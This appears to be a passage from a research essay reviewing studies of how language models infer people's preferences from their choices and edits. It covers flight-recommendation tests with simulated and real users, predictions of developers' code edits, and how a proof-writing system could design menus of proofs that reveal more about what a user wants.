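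*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives an example of how much prior knowledge of people rules out. When a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume she chose it for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically. Nothing in a standard preference model with both features makes the alphabetical explanation less likely.

Using prior knowledge from text makes the reconstruction depend on that text as well as on the record of choices. Two solvers given the same 1,000 choices could reach different conclusions because they were trained on different text. One trained on many essays praising elegant proofs might attribute a mathematician's choices to a love of elegance when the real cause was tiredness. Developers could check for this by giving the same record to solvers trained on different collections of text. Where the solvers disagreed,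 the record alone was not enough to determine the answer. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the record was enough, since the collections might share a mistake.

Language models may well share a bias about human error. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of several language models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. People expect the same of each other, as Liu and colleagues note, so text may convey people's beliefs about human choice more faithfully than their actual choices. If a mathematician rejects a constructive proof because she wrongly thinks it has a gap, a solver with this bias would be too ready to conclude that she dislikes constructive proofs.

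### Tests with simulated users

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models infer preferences from choices, and is the closest such test to the worked case. Each of 624 simulated users repeatedly picks one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user weights these features differently and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total. After each choice, the model recommends flights from 100 new menus.

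Singling out one of 624 users takes 9.3 bits, but five choices among three flights provide at most 7.9 bits. Even the exact Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, therefore makes mistakes.

| Who recommends the flight | Correct after one choice | Correct after five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33% | 33% |
| Eight language models without special training | 36–45% | 37–58% |
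| People, tested on 48 of the users | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct recommendations | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate the Bayesian calculation | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models hardly improved after the first choice, and 30 rounds instead of five did not help much. All of them are now old, and the strongest commercial one was Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current models may do better. The result about training is more lasting. Gemma learned more from the Bayesian calculation's guesses, many of them wrong, than from perfect answers, because only the guesses showed what to conclude from incomplete evidence.

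Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied the same models in a follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. They found that the Bayesian-trained Gemma agreed with the exact calculation's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. They also read estimates of the user's preferences from both models' internal activity, and found that the version trained on correct answers had more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Scoring a solver only on its outputs may therefore understate what it has inferred about people.

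*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to help interpret the movements of simulated agents, and a separate calculation to update the probability of each explanation. With GPT-4o, the results correlated strongly with those of an optimal observer (*r* = 0.94), while the results of language models without the calculation showed no significant correlation. Some movements fitted as many as three explanations, and a perfect score on those required remaining undecided between them.

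### Tests with real people

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their flight preferences and then choose from five menus. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the beginning but did not improve. The researchers attribute this to people's predictable tastes, such as wanting cheap flights, which let a model do well without learning anything about the individual. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes relying on common tastes as a weakness, because a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest flight will serve people who want something else badly.

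All the methods, including the exact Bayesian calculation, did worse with real people than with simulated ones, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The experiment cannot show whether the choices or the stated preferences were closer to what people wanted. The models trained to imitate the Bayesian calculation did better than the calculation itself, which made no allowance for inconsistency.

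Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether knowledge from text helps when people make only a few choices. In their study, 450 participants chose between responses to moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films, making 20 choices each. They represented each option by 4,096 numbers, far too many to weigh separately based on 20 choices, so they had a language model write reasons for choosing options and condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. These dimensions predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

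Random directions are a weak baseline. A purely statistical summary, which keeps the ten directions in which the options vary most, predicted film choices about as well as the written dimensions did, but it did worse on dilemmas. Even that summary used numbers from a language model, so all of these methods depended on human text.

The researchers also let some participants correct the model's inferences about them. For films, accepting or removing the model's statements did not improve predictions (an estimated change of −0.7 points), but participants clearly preferred the resulting descriptions. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it predicts their choices, though they may be endorsing a better account of what they would like to want.

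### Tests with edits

An edit can reveal more than a choice because it shows what a person would have preferred. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected AI code that 1,141 developers had accepted, along with their later changes. Language models received the original code and the developer's first edit, and had to predict the final version. The log did not include rejected suggestions.

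With the real records, the researchers could measure only how closely a prediction resembled the developer's final code. To judge whether models understood the developer's intention, they wrote 15 problems and defined the true intention in each themselves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, scoring 0.71 out of 1. In 71 per cent of their errors, the leading models undid the developer's edit and restored the original code. In one problem, a developer added a comment and a model rewrote the loop in response. The model seems to have relied more on a general idea of good code than on the edit, which was the best available evidence of what this developer wanted.

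Small models the researchers trained on real edits made fewer unnecessary changes, averaging 1.5 lines against 3.5 for the leading models. But the best of them scored only 0.53, and they often made no changes beyond the developer's first edit. They relied more on the record and were worse at inferring the developer's goal.

Much of the other research on edits simulates users with language models. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a language model receives a list of preferences, such as "structured" and "respectful", and edits text to match. Some of these simulated users act on only part of their list at a time, so the absence of an edit does not imply approval. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that models can uncover hidden preferences through conversation, though their success varies widely between tasks, but GPT-4o acts as both the user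 and the judge.

Results of this kind may not hold for people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran similar experiments with GPT-4o and with 30 people, who edited summaries to suit an assigned audience. With simulated users, two methods of inferring preferences beat a fixed system after a single edit. With real people, only one of the methods brought a significant improvement, and that was in a group of eight who all seem to have just cut sentences. The inferences were also shallow, recording that a person had shortened a summary but not by how much, and the model's later summaries were no shorter.

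### Choosing outputs that reveal more

A solver does not have to wait for informative menus, because it writes the options. It could use a menu of four proofs to vary three features independently:

| | Length | Lemmas | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1 | Short | Familiar | Yes |
| Proof 2 | Short | Unfamiliar | No |
| Proof 3 | Long | Familiar | No |
| Proof 4 | Long | Unfamiliar | Yes |

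Each pair of features appears in all four combinations, so every correlation is 0. One ambiguity remains, because someone who takes Proofs 1 and 4 may like constructive proofs, or may like familiar lemmas in short proofs and unfamiliar ones in long proofs. A second menu with the last column reversed would distinguish these tastes.

The solver can learn more from a few such menus than from a long record. Suppose it tests whether a user cares about brevity or about familiar lemmas by offering her only Proofs 2 and 3, and that she picks the proof she likes better 80 per cent of the time. If she picks the short one in eight menus out of ten, the odds in favour of brevity rise by a factor of 4⁸/4² = 4,096.

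In practice, a theorem may have no short proof that uses familiar lemmas. A solver also can't design a menu to separate two explanations until it has generated both. The formal-only solver could vary length and lemmas but would never test whether a lecture explained the choices. Developers may have to ask for informative menus explicitly, because a solver rewarded for predicting adoptions does better when one proof on the menu is obviously best. A solver that experiments on its users is also building the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

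The outputs can also influence which goals a solver infers. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a system that wrongly guesses that a simulated user likes a question-and-answer format. The user rewrites the draft for young children but keeps the questions and answers. A solver that learned from this edit would take the kept format as evidence that its guess was right. Starting from several different drafts would help expose the mistake.

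To learn about purposes, the solver would have to vary more than the style of the proof. It could offer different theorems, such as one version of the scanning result with explicit constants and another with a sharper bound but no constants. Someone building a scanner needs the constants, while a doctoral student might prefer the sharper bound. The solver could also change the consequences of a choice, for example by delivering one of the proofs a day later. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a learner that similarly chooses a series of environments and observes how an expert acts in each. Cao and colleagues proved that such experiments can identify rewards, but only for a chooser who follows a known rule.

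No menu can separate two purposes that lead a person to rank every possible output the same way. An engineer who wants to help patients and one who wants to sell scanners may both need the explicit constants, the same proof and the same delivery date. The formal-only and full-log solvers would have no information that these purposes exist. The text-trained solver could identify both purposes and which is more common among engineers, but that knowledge would come from its training text, not from this engineer's choices.
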